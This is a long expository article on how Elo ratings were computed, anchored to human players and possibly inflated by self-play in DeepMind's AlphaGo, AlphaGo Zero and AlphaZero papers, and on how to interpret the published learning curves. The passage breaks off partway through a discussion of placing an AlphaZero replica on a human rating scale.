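# Elo curves in the AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero papers and how to interpret them

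## The Elo scale and AlphaGo's first ratings against human players

Between 2016 and 2018 DeepMind, a London artificial-intelligence company owned by Google, published three papers on programs that learn to play board games. All three report the programs' strength as Elo ratings. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other. The best-known graphs plot a program's rating against training time, from random play to above the level of the strongest humans within hours or days. How much readers can conclude from these curves depends on how DeepMind computed the ratings and tied them to human players, and both procedures go back to the first paper.

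In Go, the game in that paper, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can work through all the continuations. DeepMind's program AlphaGo used neural networks to propose promising moves and estimate who was winning. It combined these networks with a tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves before choosing one. The same program playing without search is called the raw network. AlphaGo trained partly through self-play, which means playing games against itself or its earlier versions.

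*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) introduced the names still used for the versions of AlphaGo. AlphaGo Fan beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017, and AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. AlphaZero, its generalised successor, trained separately for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go.

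### From rating gaps to win probabilities

In its usual form the Elo formula for a player A with rating $R_A$ against a player B with rating $R_B$ is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Under the Elo formula, equally rated players each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 200 points raises the stronger player's chance to 76%, and a lead of 400 points raises it to 91%, or odds of ten to one. The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating doesn't change its predictions. A reader therefore can't interpret a rating of 3,140 without knowing who else is on the list and where its zero is set.

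DeepMind computed its ratings with BayesElo, a program by Rémi Coulom. BayesElo finds the set of ratings that best accounts for a whole table of results, whereas chess federations adjust a player's rating a little after each event. A game between two weak programs can therefore shift the estimate for a strong one that has played either. BayesElo also starts from a prior, a mild assumption that the players are not too far apart in strength, which keeps a player with a perfect score from getting an infinite rating. The calculation gives only the differences between ratings, so one player's rating has to be fixed in advance. That player is the anchor, and its rating sets the level for the rest of the opponent pool (the players whose games against one another determine the ratings).

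There is a small trap in the published formula. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, printed it with a natural exponent and the constant 1/400:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(\frac{e(b) - e(a)}{400}\right)}$$

where $e(\cdot)$ stands for the rating. Taken literally, a 230-point gap gives $1/(1 + e^{-0.575})$, which is 64%. But in the caption to their tournament chart the same authors equate 230 points with a 79% chance of winning, and 79% is what $1/(1 + 10^{-0.575})$ comes to. The game results agree with the caption. AlphaGo on a single machine had a rating of 2,890, and a variant without the network that evaluates positions had 2,416. The full program won 95% of their games, with a 95% confidence interval from 93% to 96%. The 474-point gap predicts 94% in base 10 and 77% with the natural exponent.

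So the ratings are on the ordinary base-10 scale, and the exponent in the printed formula lacks a factor of about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10). In the 2017 caption, Silver and colleagues equate a 200-point lead with a 75% chance of winning, which also fits base 10; the natural exponent would give 62%. Using the published ratings in the printed formula therefore understates every favourite's chance of winning.

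### The 2016 tournament

To rate AlphaGo, DeepMind ran an internal tournament among variants of AlphaGo and five other Go programs, with up to 5 seconds of computation per move. Crazy Stone and Zen were the strongest commercial programs at the time, Pachi and Fuego were the strongest open-source ones, and GnuGo used older search methods.

| Player | Hardware | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, distributed | 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs | 3,140 |
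| Fan Hui | (human) | 2,908, fixed |
| AlphaGo, single machine | 48 CPUs, 8 GPUs | 2,890 |
| Crazy Stone | 32 CPUs | 1,929 |
| Zen | 8 CPUs | 1,888 |
| Pachi | 16 CPUs | 1,298 |
| Fuego | 16 CPUs | 1,148 |
| GnuGo | 1 CPU | 431 |

Single-machine AlphaGo won 494 of its 495 games against the other programs, an impressive score but too lopsided to give a precise rating. If all 495 games had been against one opponent, 494 wins would put AlphaGo about 1,080 points ahead and 493 wins about 960, so one game would change its lead by about 120 points. DeepMind got around this by also playing games in which three of the opponents received four handicap stones, and rating the handicapped versions as separate players. Crazy Stone with four stones was rated 2,526, well up in the gap between AlphaGo and the other programs, and AlphaGo beat it in 77% of games. The distributed version of AlphaGo won 77%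 of its games against the single-machine version, with an interval from 70% to 82%, and all its games against the other programs.

The ratings are not accurate to four digits. Distributed AlphaGo with 176 GPUs is rated 61 points above the same program with 112 GPUs, yet it won 36% of the games between them, with an interval from 20% to 57%. It is also slightly unclear which time limit the ratings reflect, because the ratings of 2,890 and 3,140, and the higher-rated version's 77% win rate against the other, appear both in the 5-second tournament and in a hardware comparison at 2 seconds a move. Ratings also depend on hardware. Single-machine AlphaGo is rated 2,890 with eight GPUs and 2,181 with one.

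A more basic limitation is that Elo gives each player a single number, which assumes that rating gaps add up. This is stronger than ordinary transitivity, where A beats C if A beats B and B beats C. If A is 200 points above B and B is 200 above C, then A must score 91% against C. The assumption fails for two AlphaGo variants in the 2016 results. One judged positions only by rollouts, meaning fast simulated games played to the end, and the other only by the value network. The rollout variant's rating is 239 points higher, which predicts that it would win 80% of the games between them. It won 61%, with an interval from 52% to 69%. Part of its rating lead came from doing better against other opponents, including Crazy Stone with its four handicap stones, and a single number per player cannot express that difference.

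### Fan Hui as the anchor

DeepMind used one human player, Fan Hui, to place AlphaGo relative to people. He was a 2-dan professional living in Europe. Silver and colleagues fixed his rating at 2,908, the value on goratings.org when they submitted the paper in November 2015. The site is Coulom's list of ratings for professional players.

Fan Hui and distributed AlphaGo played ten games between 5 and 9 October 2015, two a day. In the five formal games, each side had an hour followed by three overtime periods of 30 seconds, and AlphaGo won 5–0. In the five informal games, each side had only the three 30-second periods, and AlphaGo won 3–2. Fan Hui chose the conditions, and both sides agreed beforehand that only the formal games would decide the match. For the rating, DeepMind added all ten results to the tournament table and ignored the differences in time controls.

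Winning eight games in ten means odds of four to one, which corresponds to a rating gap of $400 \times \log_{10} 4 \approx 241$ points. The reported gap is 3,140 − 2,908 = 232 points, which is nine points smaller, about what one would expect from a prior that pulls ratings together.

Google's *AlphaGo* (2016), the company's announcement of the result, describes the rating chart as the product of thousands of games. Nearly all of those were between programs. Only ten involved a human, and every comparison of AlphaGo with human players depends on those ten. AlphaGo won eight of them, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 49% to 94% for its win rate, or a lead over Fan Hui of roughly zero to 490 rating points. The five formal games alone would have put the lower end near 46 points and set no upper limit, since a perfect score is compatible with any lead, however large. The five informal games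 alone point to a lead of about 70. If the true lead was 400 rather than 232, every program's rating, including GnuGo's, would rise by 168 points, and the gaps between the programs would not change.

Even the interval overstates the strength of the evidence, because it treats the ten games as independent trials under the same conditions. Fan Hui told Scientific American that he had expected to win, and that he changed his strategy and fought more after losing the first game.

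### How goratings.org rates professionals

Coulom launched the site in July 2015. He wrote on the Go forum Life in 19x19 that he had applied his own rating method to game records from go4go.net, a commercial database (Rémi, 2015). He thought the database held nearly all the games of strong players, but not of weaker ones. A forum user interpreted a 104-point gap on the list as a 64.5% chance of winning, which is the figure the base-10 Elo formula gives, and Coulom confirmed that the ratings worked like traditional Elo.

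Coulom's *Whole-History Rating*, the paper DeepMind cites for its Elo scale, describes this method. It starts from the same model of win probabilities but lets each player's strength change over time, and it estimates the entire rating history of all players in one calculation. A game from this month can therefore change a player's rating on the site for last year, and a result between two professionals changes the ratings of people who have played neither of them.

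In August 2015 a forum member asked why the top player's rating had kept rising over the decades. Rémi (2015) replied that his model assumes no progress on average and gives newcomers a weak prior of 2,000 points, so a larger number of weak players in the recent data could raise the top player's rating. He added that comparing today's ratings with past ones means little without a player of fixed strength, such as a machine, to anchor the scale. A few months later, DeepMind instead anchored its programs' ratings to that of a human player.

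The list's zero point also shifted. In July 2015 the site had Lee Sedol at 2,590 and its top player, Park Junghwan, at 2,680, both well below Fan Hui's 2,908 in November. By early 2016 Lee was at about 3,515. No leading professional gains 900 points in half a year, so the list as a whole had moved up. Ratings from the same period can still be compared, and Fan Hui's 2,908 and Lee's 3,515 are close enough in time.

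### What the ratings predicted for Lee Sedol

Lee Sedol agreed to play five games in Seoul in March 2016. He was ranked around fourth or fifth on goratings.org; *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016), a blog post written after the second game, lists him fourth. His exact rating that week matters little, because a difference of 30 points either way would keep AlphaGo's predicted score per game between 9% and 12%.

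With ratings of 3,140 for AlphaGo and 3,515 for Lee, the gap is 375 points, and the Elo formula gives AlphaGo about a 10% chance of winning each game, or about half a win over five games. If the games are independent, its chance of winning at least three was about 1%, and its chance of winning at least four was about 1 in 1,900.

Go players who had not done this arithmetic mostly expected the same result. In a poll attached to the forum thread *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?* (2016), 80 of 113 voters expected Lee to win, and the most popular forecast was 4–1 in his favour. In *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game*, Youkyung Lee (2016) reported for the Associated Press two weeks before the match that Lee Sedol was sure he would win in March but less sure about a rematch a year later.

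AlphaGo won 4–1. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) records the last game as close until the very end, with Lee resigning after 280 moves.

AlphaGo scored 80% against Fan Hui in October and 80% against Lee in March, which suggests a rating about 240 points above its opponent's in each match. But Goratings.org rated Lee roughly 600 points above Fan Hui. Either AlphaGo had gained some 600 points in five months, or the scale was inaccurate somewhere between a European 2-dan and one of the best players alive, or both were partly true.

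Luck is a poor explanation for AlphaGo's combined results in ten games against Fan Hui and five against Lee. If AlphaGo had not changed between the matches and the goratings gap between the two players was correct, the single rating that best fits both results would be about 3,490. A player with that rating would lose two or more of ten games to Fan Hui about 4% of the time, and win four or more of five against Lee about 15% of the time. The probability of both is less than 1%.

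The goratings gap between Fan Hui and Lee is less reliable. Before the match, a participant in the same thread had warned that people were making too much of it and pointed to odd placings on the list. Andy Liu, an American professional with only a handful of games in the database, was rated 300 points above Fan Hui and ahead of veterans like Yoda Norimoto and Nie Weiping. Another user replied that some of the other surprising placings reflected real changes in form. But players in Europe and America seldom play the leading Asian professionals, so few games connect their ratings to those at the top. If the true gap between Fan Hui and Lee was 300 points rather than 600, an unchanged AlphaGo about 375 points above Fan Hui would lose at least two of ten games to him 28% of the time and win at least four of five against Lee 35% of the time, so neither result would be surprising. The fifteen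 games against humans are not enough by themselves to show whether AlphaGo improved or the ratings overstated the gap between its opponents.

The program that played in Seoul was different from AlphaGo Fan, so the most natural reading is that there was a large real gain, with an error of unknown size in the human scale on top of it. AlphaGo Lee ran on 48 of Google's own machine-learning chips, called TPUs, where AlphaGo Fan had used 176 GPUs, and DeepMind had kept developing the program through the winter. AlphaGo Lee was later rated 3,739, which is 595 points above AlphaGo Fan's 3,144. This is very close to the 600 points needed, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because DeepMind included the two human matches when it calculated those ratings, and ratings from games between related programs are also subject to self-play inflation. Uberdude (2016), a strong amateur who had expected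 Lee to win 5–0 or 4–1, wrote in the same thread after the last game that nobody outside DeepMind had known how much AlphaGo had improved since October.

The 3,140 rating was therefore out of date for forecasting the match, and it was uncertain by a few hundred points even for the version it described.

Goratings.org later listed AlphaGo among the professionals. The site leaves out players who have only won or only lost, so AlphaGo would probably not have appeared without Lee Sedol's win in the fourth game. AlphaGo had played no public game since March, but on 18 July 2016 it replaced the Chinese professional Ke Jie in first place, according to China Daily's *AlphaGo now world's No 1 Go player* (2016). The newspaper explained that a player's score on this list changes with the scores of past opponents, so AlphaGo's score would rise whenever Lee's did.

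## What the AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero curves report

The 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero contains two learning curves, a tournament chart and the results of two long matches. These involve two versions of AlphaGo Zero and three thinking times, differences that are easy to miss because all the results concern playing strength on the same Elo scale. DeepMind allowed 0.4 seconds a move for the curves, 5 seconds a move for the tournament, and two hours per player plus overtime for the matches.

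### The three-day run

AlphaGo Zero began with a neural network whose weights were random. It played games against itself, choosing each move with a tree search of 1,600 simulated continuations, and the network then learned to predict which moves the search preferred and who won the game. The improved network made the next round of searches stronger. After every 1,000 training steps, the latest version played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them, which corresponds to a lead of 35 Elo points.

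Silver and colleagues computed the curve from evaluation games between successive versions and games against baseline programs, whose ratings they kept at the 2016 values. The first run lasted three days, with 4.9 million self-play games and a network of 20 blocks (the repeated units that give the network its depth). AlphaGo Zero passed AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours. Within 24 hours it had also passed a program with the same network design that DeepMind had trained on human games. The human-trained network still predicted 54% of professionals' moves correctly, against AlphaGo Zero's 49%, so AlphaGo Zero did not overtake it by playing more like a professional.

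Those 36 hours of training used a lot of hardware. At 0.4 seconds a move and about 150 moves a game, 4.9 million games take more than nine years of searching. To finish them in three days, DeepMind must have been running about 1,100 searches at once, or somewhat fewer if many games ended early by resignation. Another 64 GPUs updated the network.

After 72 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 under the conditions of the Seoul match, running on one machine with four TPUs. A player with a 97% chance of winning each game, which corresponds to a lead of about 600 Elo points, would win 100 games in a row about 5% of the time. The score therefore supports a lead of at least about 600 points at 95% confidence but, like any perfect score, sets no upper limit.

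In the 2018 forum thread *AlphaZero paper published in journal Science*, Uberdude put the finished three-day version at about 4,350 on DeepMind's graphs, 611 points above AlphaGo Lee's 3,739. With a lead of that size, AlphaGo Zero would be expected to lose about three games in 100 and would have only a 5% chance of losing none. It may have been lucky, or it may have gained more than AlphaGo Lee from having two hours to think, and the score is consistent with either explanation.

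DeepMind also used Elo ratings to compare network designs. It trained four networks on the same set of AlphaGo Zero's games and combined each with AlphaGo Zero's search, at 5 seconds a move. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's design with a residual one, in which each block adds a correction to its input, raised the rating by over 600 points. Merging the separate networks for choosing moves and judging positions into one added around another 600.

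### The 40-day run and the tournament

DeepMind then started again from random play with a 40-block network. This run lasted 40 days and produced 29 million self-play games. In the company's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) plotted the run's curve against dashed horizontal lines for AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master. The curve crossed the Master line after 21 days, according to Discover.

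The ratings people usually quote come from a separate tournament with 5 seconds per move. The values in the last two columns below come from applying the base-10 Elo formula to the published ratings.

| Player | Hardware | Elo rating | Lead over the next player | Predicted win rate against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 4 TPUs | 5,185 | 327 | 87% |
| AlphaGo Master | 4 TPUs | 4,858 | 1,119 | 99.8% |
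| AlphaGo Lee | 48 TPUs | 3,739 | 595 | 97% |
| AlphaGo Fan | 176 GPUs | 3,144 | 89 | 63% |
| AlphaGo Zero's raw network | (no tree search) | 3,055 | | |

DeepMind anchored the Elo scale by keeping AlphaGo Fan, Crazy Stone, Pachi and GnuGo at their 2016 tournament ratings. (AlphaGo Fan's 3,144 is four points above the 3,140 published in 2016, a negligible difference.) DeepMind also included the results of the Fan Hui and Lee Sedol matches to counter what it calls self-play bias.

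The paper's list of anchored players includes no humans, which is slightly puzzling, because Lee Sedol's five games could tie AlphaGo Lee to the human scale only if DeepMind had fixed his rating too. Otherwise BayesElo would have placed him about 240 points below AlphaGo Lee, whatever AlphaGo Lee's rating was. DeepMind probably did fix Lee Sedol's rating, since AlphaGo Lee's 3,739 is 224 points above the roughly 3,515 that goratings.org gave him at the time, and a 4–1 result implies about that gap. The paper mentions no other human games, so all the ratings above AlphaGo Lee come from games between programs.

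### How far one-sided scores can support large gaps

The gap between AlphaGo Zero and Master is the easiest to check because DeepMind also played a separate 100-game match between them, with two hours for each player. AlphaGo Zero won 89–11. Its 327-point lead in the tournament ratings predicts 87 wins. The match result alone implies a lead of 363 points, with a 95% interval from about 255 to 470, so the tournament figure fits well even though the thinking times were very different.

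Master's 60–0 record against professionals is harder to use because it gives only a lower bound on Master's rating. It supports a lead of at least about 500 points over Master's average opponent. If that opponent was rated near 3,500, Master was rated at least about 4,000. DeepMind's figure of 4,858 would put Master more than 1,350 points ahead, which means it would lose about one game in 2,500. Master would have needed about 7,000 wins in a row to support a lead that large at 95% confidence. The 60 games are compatible with DeepMind's rating, but just as compatible with one several hundred points lower.

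The 1,119-point gap between Master and AlphaGo Lee is also uncertain, since no program in the tournament had a rating between theirs. With that gap, AlphaGo Lee should win about one game in 630. In a match of a few hundred games, Master would most likely win every game, as it would if the true gap were 1,500 points. When direct results are this one-sided, the rating depends heavily on BayesElo's prior, on one or two losses, and on whether the Elo formula holds for such lopsided pairings.

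The learning curves get around this problem because earlier versions of AlphaGo Zero fill the rating gap between AlphaGo Lee and Master. Each version plays opponents close to its own strength, so their games help estimate the difference between them. The total gap is then the sum of many small ones, which is a valid measure only if rating gaps add up. Some gaps can hardly be measured any other way, such as the 2,130 points between AlphaGo Zero with search and its raw network, which correspond to odds of about 200,000 to one.

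Some readers tried to convert the Elo gaps into handicap stones, which would allow a direct test. In the 2018 forum thread, John Fairbairn guessed that 600 points between professionals were worth about three stones. That would mean the best program could give the top human about nine, though he doubted it could give even half that many. Uberdude objected to the conversion itself and pointed to LeelaZero, an open-source program built along the same lines as AlphaGo Zero. It easily beat the player Haylee in an even game and when giving two stones, then lost easily when giving three. One would expect a human that dominant at two stones to win at three as well.

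### AlphaZero's three curves

DeepMind published AlphaZero's curves twice. They first appeared in a December 2017 preprint, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017). A revised version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2018), appeared in *Science* a year later.

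AlphaZero updated a single network continuously, without the 55% test. DeepMind trained it for 700,000 steps in each game and rated versions saved during training in a tournament at one second a move. Each tournament also included a baseline program, whose rating DeepMind fixed at a publicly available value. The baselines were Stockfish (the 2016 TCEC computer chess champion), Elmo (the 2017 computer shogi world champion) and, for Go, AlphaGo Lee.

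The three scales therefore share only the formula. No player links chess to shogi or Go, so a higher rating in one game than in another does not mean that AlphaZero is better at it. In both chess and shogi, the level of the entire curve depends on a single program unrelated to AlphaZero. No humans played in any of these rating games.

AlphaZero passed Stockfish after 4 hours (300,000 steps), Elmo after 2 hours (110,000 steps) and AlphaGo Lee after 30 hours (74,000 steps). The preprint had given 8 hours and 165,000 steps for Go. In a post to the computer-go mailing list, *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, Yamashita (2019) pointed out that the total training time for Go had also grown from 34 hours to 13 days, and the number of self-play games from 21 million to 140 million. He asked whether this was a typo.

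The AlphaZero preprint and the later paper probably give different times for passing AlphaGo Lee because DeepMind did a new training run, not because of a misprint. Each set of figures is internally consistent. In the preprint, 165,000 of 700,000 steps is about 24% of the run, and 24% of 34 hours is about 8 hours. In the later paper, 74,000 steps is about 11% of the run, which lasted 13 days, so the system passed AlphaGo Lee after about 33 hours. If the games were spread evenly over the steps, the new run needed about 15 million games to pass AlphaGo Lee and the old one about 5 million, although the new run took fewer than half as many steps. The time needed to pass the same opponent with the same algorithm therefore depended on how DeepMind set up the training.

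Training time also depended on the hardware. In both the preprint and the later paper, 5,000 first-generation TPUs generated the self-play games, while second-generation TPUs (64 in the preprint, 16 in the later paper) trained the network. Complete training took about 9 hours in chess, 12 hours in shogi and 13 days in Go. AlphaZero played its matches on a machine with four first-generation TPUs. If that machine had generated the training games, passing Stockfish would have taken about seven months instead of 4 hours, and passing AlphaGo Lee more than four years. According to Silver and colleagues, independent training runs reached similar performance, so the curves did not depend on one unusually good run.

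### AlphaZero's match scores as rating gaps

DeepMind also played the finished version of AlphaZero for each game against a strong program. The leads below count a draw as half a win.

| Game | Opponent | Preprint, 100 games | Lead | 2018 paper | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish 8 | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses | 100 | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses | 52 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | 402 | won 91.2% | 406 |
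| Go | AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 60 wins, 40 losses | 70 | won 61% | 78 |

AlphaZero's chess lead looks small given that it won 155 games and lost six, because the other 839 games were draws. Counting only the 161 decisive games, its lead would be about 565 points. The draws bring its score down to 57%, and even if it had won every decisive game, its lead would have been only 56 points. Silver and colleagues write in a note that frequent draws in high-level chess tend to compress the Elo scale compared with shogi or Go. A chess curve may therefore flatten near the top because games are ending in draws, even if the program is still improving.

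In Go, AlphaZero played the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), called its opponent "the strongest Go player known", but that description fits the 40-day version. Adding 78 points to the forum estimate of 4,350 puts AlphaZero at about 4,430, and Uberdude put it at roughly 4,500. Both figures are well below Master's 4,858 and the 40-day version's 5,185, so the published results do not show that AlphaZero was DeepMind's strongest Go program.

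AlphaZero also had more training than AlphaGo Zero before their match in Go, although the 2018 paper describes both programs as trained for 700,000 steps. Each AlphaZero step used 4,096 positions, compared with 2,048 for AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero played 140 million self-play games, nearly 29 times as many as AlphaGo Zero's three-day run produced.

### The dispute over Stockfish

The preprint's chess match drew immediate criticism. DeepMind had given Stockfish 64 processor threads, one gigabyte of hash memory (where it stores positions it has already examined) and a fixed minute per move. Doggers's *AlphaZero Chess* quotes Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, who thought the results were not particularly meaningful. He said Stockfish's programmers had put a lot of work into having it decide when to spend extra time on a move, and the fixed minute made that work useless. He also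 said that the version was a year old, that nobody had properly tested it with so many threads, and that the hash memory was far too small for them. Romstad expected a much higher share of draws under normal conditions. He called the "4 hours of learning" highly misleading, given the hardware used.

The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura compared AlphaZero's match against Stockfish to a Google supercomputer playing against his laptop. The comparison is fair for the training but not for the match, in which AlphaZero used a single machine and Stockfish ran on hardware considerably more powerful than a laptop.

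DeepMind changed most of these conditions for the 1,000-game match in the 2018 paper. Each side had three hours plus 15 seconds a move. Stockfish ran with its settings from the 2016 TCEC final, which were 44 threads on 44 cores, 32 gigabytes of hash memory and a database of solved endgames, according to Chess Programming Wiki. Draws rose from 72% to 84%, as Romstad had predicted, and AlphaZero still won clearly, but its lead fell by about half. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop, since the 95% intervals are roughly 67 to 134 Elo points for the first match and 44 to 60 for the second. But AlphaZero had changed as well, so the drop does not measure the effect of Stockfish's settings alone.

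AlphaZero also beat a development version of Stockfish from January 2018 and a version with a strong opening book. It still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. Stockfish began to outscore it only at time odds of 30 to one (Pete, 2018, *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*). In shogi, AlphaZero won 46% of its games against Elmo with a hundredth of Elmo's thinking time. A rating gap between two programs that search so differently applies only to the thinking times used in their games.

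Laskos, in *Alphazero news*, a thread on a computer-chess forum, objected that nearly all the important results were against Stockfish 8, and that the match against the newer version started from a single opening position. From the games with an opening book and with TCEC's openings, he judged AlphaZero somewhat weaker than Stockfish 10, which was already out when the paper appeared. Those games are hard to interpret, however, because many of the TCEC openings favour one side, and AlphaZero partly randomised its early moves against the opening book to avoid repeating games. According to the paper, both practices led to more losses.

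A match against Stockfish 10 would have settled the question, but outsiders could not arrange one because DeepMind did not release AlphaZero. Matthew Lai, who worked on the project, said in the same thread that the program was too closely tied to Google's own systems (matthewlai, 2018, *Alphazero news*). He thought releasing it would take a lot of work for little scientific value, and said DeepMind had published detailed pseudocode so that others could build their own.

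## Tests of whether self-play ratings overstate strength

In the 2017 AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues at DeepMind warn that without the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's ratings would be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias". They do not give the uncorrected ratings, so readers can't tell how large the correction was. No games against humans were used to correct the ratings above AlphaGo Lee's, so the same bias could still affect AlphaGo Master's 4,858 and AlphaGo Zero's 5,185.

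### How the inflation arises

AlphaGo Zero's promotion rule shows how self-play ratings can overstate strength. To be promoted, a new network had to win more than 55% of 400 games against its predecessor, a lead of about 35 Elo points, so a hundred promotions add up to about 3,500 points. That total is right only if each new network improved as much against other opponents as against its predecessor. But each new network had learned from its predecessor's games, so part of its advantage may have come from exploiting that network's particular mistakes.

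Suppose that 25 of the 35 points gained at each promotion come from generally better play, and the other 10 from play that works only against the predecessor. After a hundred promotions, the self-play rating has risen by 3,500 points, but strength against unrelated opponents has risen by only 2,500. A match between the first and last networks would not reveal the difference, because the last network would win every game in either case. Even a 2,500-point lead means odds of about 1.8 million to one.

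Luck can also add to the total. If training had stalled and every candidate was as strong as the best network, about 2% of candidates would still win more than 220 of their 400 games. DeepMind tested roughly 700 candidates in the three-day run, so around 14 would have passed by chance, adding at least 500 points to a rating based only on promotion matches.

The baseline programs in DeepMind's published curves should limit the inflation, but those from 2016 had ratings of about 3,140 at most. Once AlphaGo Zero was beating them in nearly every game, those games provided little evidence of how much further it had improved. AlphaZero's Go curve has the same weakness because its only baseline was AlphaGo Lee.

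AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11, close to the score their ratings predicted. This result supports the size of the rating gap between the two programs. It doesn't show how much of that gap would remain against an unrelated opponent, because Master used the same network architecture, learning algorithm and search method as AlphaGo Zero, according to Silver and colleagues.

### Self-play ratings in open replications

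In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) trained a network for 1.5 million steps using Facebook's open reimplementation of AlphaZero for Go. They calculated its self-play rating by adding up the rating gaps between consecutive saved versions, once with versions 25,000 steps apart and once with versions 50,000 steps apart. Both curves rose almost throughout, but the closer spacing gave higher ratings for the same networks.

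For example, suppose version B wins 60% of its games against A, and C wins 60% against B. Adding the two Elo gaps puts C 141 points above A. If C wins only 65% of its games against A, a direct comparison puts it 108 points above A. Rating C through B therefore adds 33 points to its lead over A, even though C plays no better.

Tian and colleagues also used Nash averaging, a method that David Balduzzi and colleagues proposed in 2018. It scores each version against a weighted mixture of all the versions, chosen so that no single version can beat the mixture on average. By this measure, ELF OpenGo got worse between about 300,000 and 400,000 steps, a decline that did not appear in the self-play Elo curves.

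Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero's learning progressed smoothly, without the oscillations or forgetting that earlier research had suggested. ELF OpenGo's results weaken this evidence of steady improvement, because its self-play curve was also mostly smooth while the program was getting worse. AlphaGo Zero may still have improved steadily, since its promotion test prevented clearly weaker networks from generating training games, and ELF OpenGo, which largely followed AlphaZero's design, may have been less stable.

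Leela Zero, an open-source program that volunteers trained over several years, had a self-play rating of about 16,000. That number can't be compared directly with AlphaGo Zero's 5,185, because Leela Zero's scale puts random play at zero. In an April 2020 discussion on the Life in 19x19 forum, *"Indefinite improvement" for AlphaZero-like engines*, a member called gennan used Leela Zero's rating to estimate that perfect play would be rated no higher than 21,600. Another member, moha, objected that the rating could keep climbing long after the program had stopped improving, and did not measure a reproducible difference in strength.

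David Wu, the developer of the open-source Go program KataGo, suggested in the same thread that even very large Elo gaps near perfect play might be real. He imagined five players, A to E, each of whom beats the next 90% of the time because their mistakes lose a tenth of a point less per game. Each step is worth 382 Elo points, so A is about 1,530 Elo points above E but plays only 0.4 points better on the board. The ratings in this example correctly predict who wins, and would mislead only a reader who took a gap of 1,530 Elo points to mean a large difference in the quality of play.

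Amateur results give some support for this. gennan estimated from the European Go Federation's historical data that one rank, roughly one handicap stone, was worth about 50 Elo points among players around 10 kyu (casual club players), 100 at 1 dan and 200 at 7 dan. A 600-point lead would then mean about twelve stones at 10 kyu and three at 7 dan.

### Gains against unrelated opponents

Self-play training produces strength that carries over to other opponents. Tian and colleagues had an early version of ELF OpenGo play five games against each of four professionals, all ranked in the world's top 30. The program had 50 seconds a move, while the humans had unlimited time and extra pay for winning. It won all 20 games, which implies a lead of at least about 315 Elo points at 95% confidence. It also beat Leela Zero 980–18, a lead of about 700 points.

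The AlphaZero preprint provides similar evidence for chess. AlphaZero beat Stockfish, which was not part of its training. It also won when games started from each of the 12 openings most popular with human players, so it didn't need to steer the game into openings it preferred.

KataGo's tests are especially useful because its successive versions did not play each other. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, had them play saved versions of Leela Zero and the final ELF OpenGo network, with 1,600 positions searched per move, and calculated ratings from about 21,000 games. KataGo's rating still rose above ELF OpenGo's. In three 400-game matches between the two, with different search settings, KataGo led by 69 to 96 Elo points, with a margin of error of about 36.

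These results don't show how large the inflation is, because Wu did not publish a self-play rating for the same versions of KataGo. The scale may also be somewhat inflated, since Leela Zero's versions played only versions close to them in the training sequence. The programs were not entirely independent either, because Leela Zero had trained partly on games generated with ELF OpenGo networks.

Master's 60–0 record against professionals and AlphaZero's wins against Stockfish and Elmo show that the rating gains of DeepMind's programs were not mostly an artefact of self-play. But these results establish only minimum leads over those opponents, so AlphaGo Zero's rating could still be inflated by several hundred points.

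### When one number cannot describe the results

A second problem is that rating gaps may not add up, even when the order of the players is clear. The rollout and value-network variants in AlphaGo's 2016 tournament were one example. Having every program play many unrelated opponents would not fix this.

*Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Ota, Osa and colleagues, 2026) reports a small tournament in the board game Othello, in which several programs played 100 games against each other. The paper's version of AlphaZero scored 87% against an older open-source implementation, a lead of 330 Elo points. Both programs scored 97% against a player that chose its moves at random, so the lead did not appear there. Elo would have predicted 99.5% for the stronger program, though with so few games, chance may explain part of the shortfall.

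Cycles are a more serious failure, because no ranking can describe them. In rock-paper-scissors, all three choices get the same rating if each appears once in the pool. If a second copy of scissors is added, rock gets the highest rating because it now has two opponents it can beat, even though no player has become better or worse.

### One AlphaZero program, several human ratings

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, ran into these problems when they tried to place an AlphaZero replica on the goratings.org scale. Other researchers had trained a program that beat the replica in 65% of games, and Wang and colleagues wanted to know how strong the replica was by human standards. It searched 800 positions per move and had never played a human, but it had published ratings relative to GnuGo and Pachi, two programs whose approximate human ranks were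 known.

Wang and colleagues converted those ranks to ratings on the European Go Federation's scale and added the replica's lead over each program. They then converted the result to the goratings scale using the ratings of Ilya Shikshin, a leading European professional who appears on both lists.

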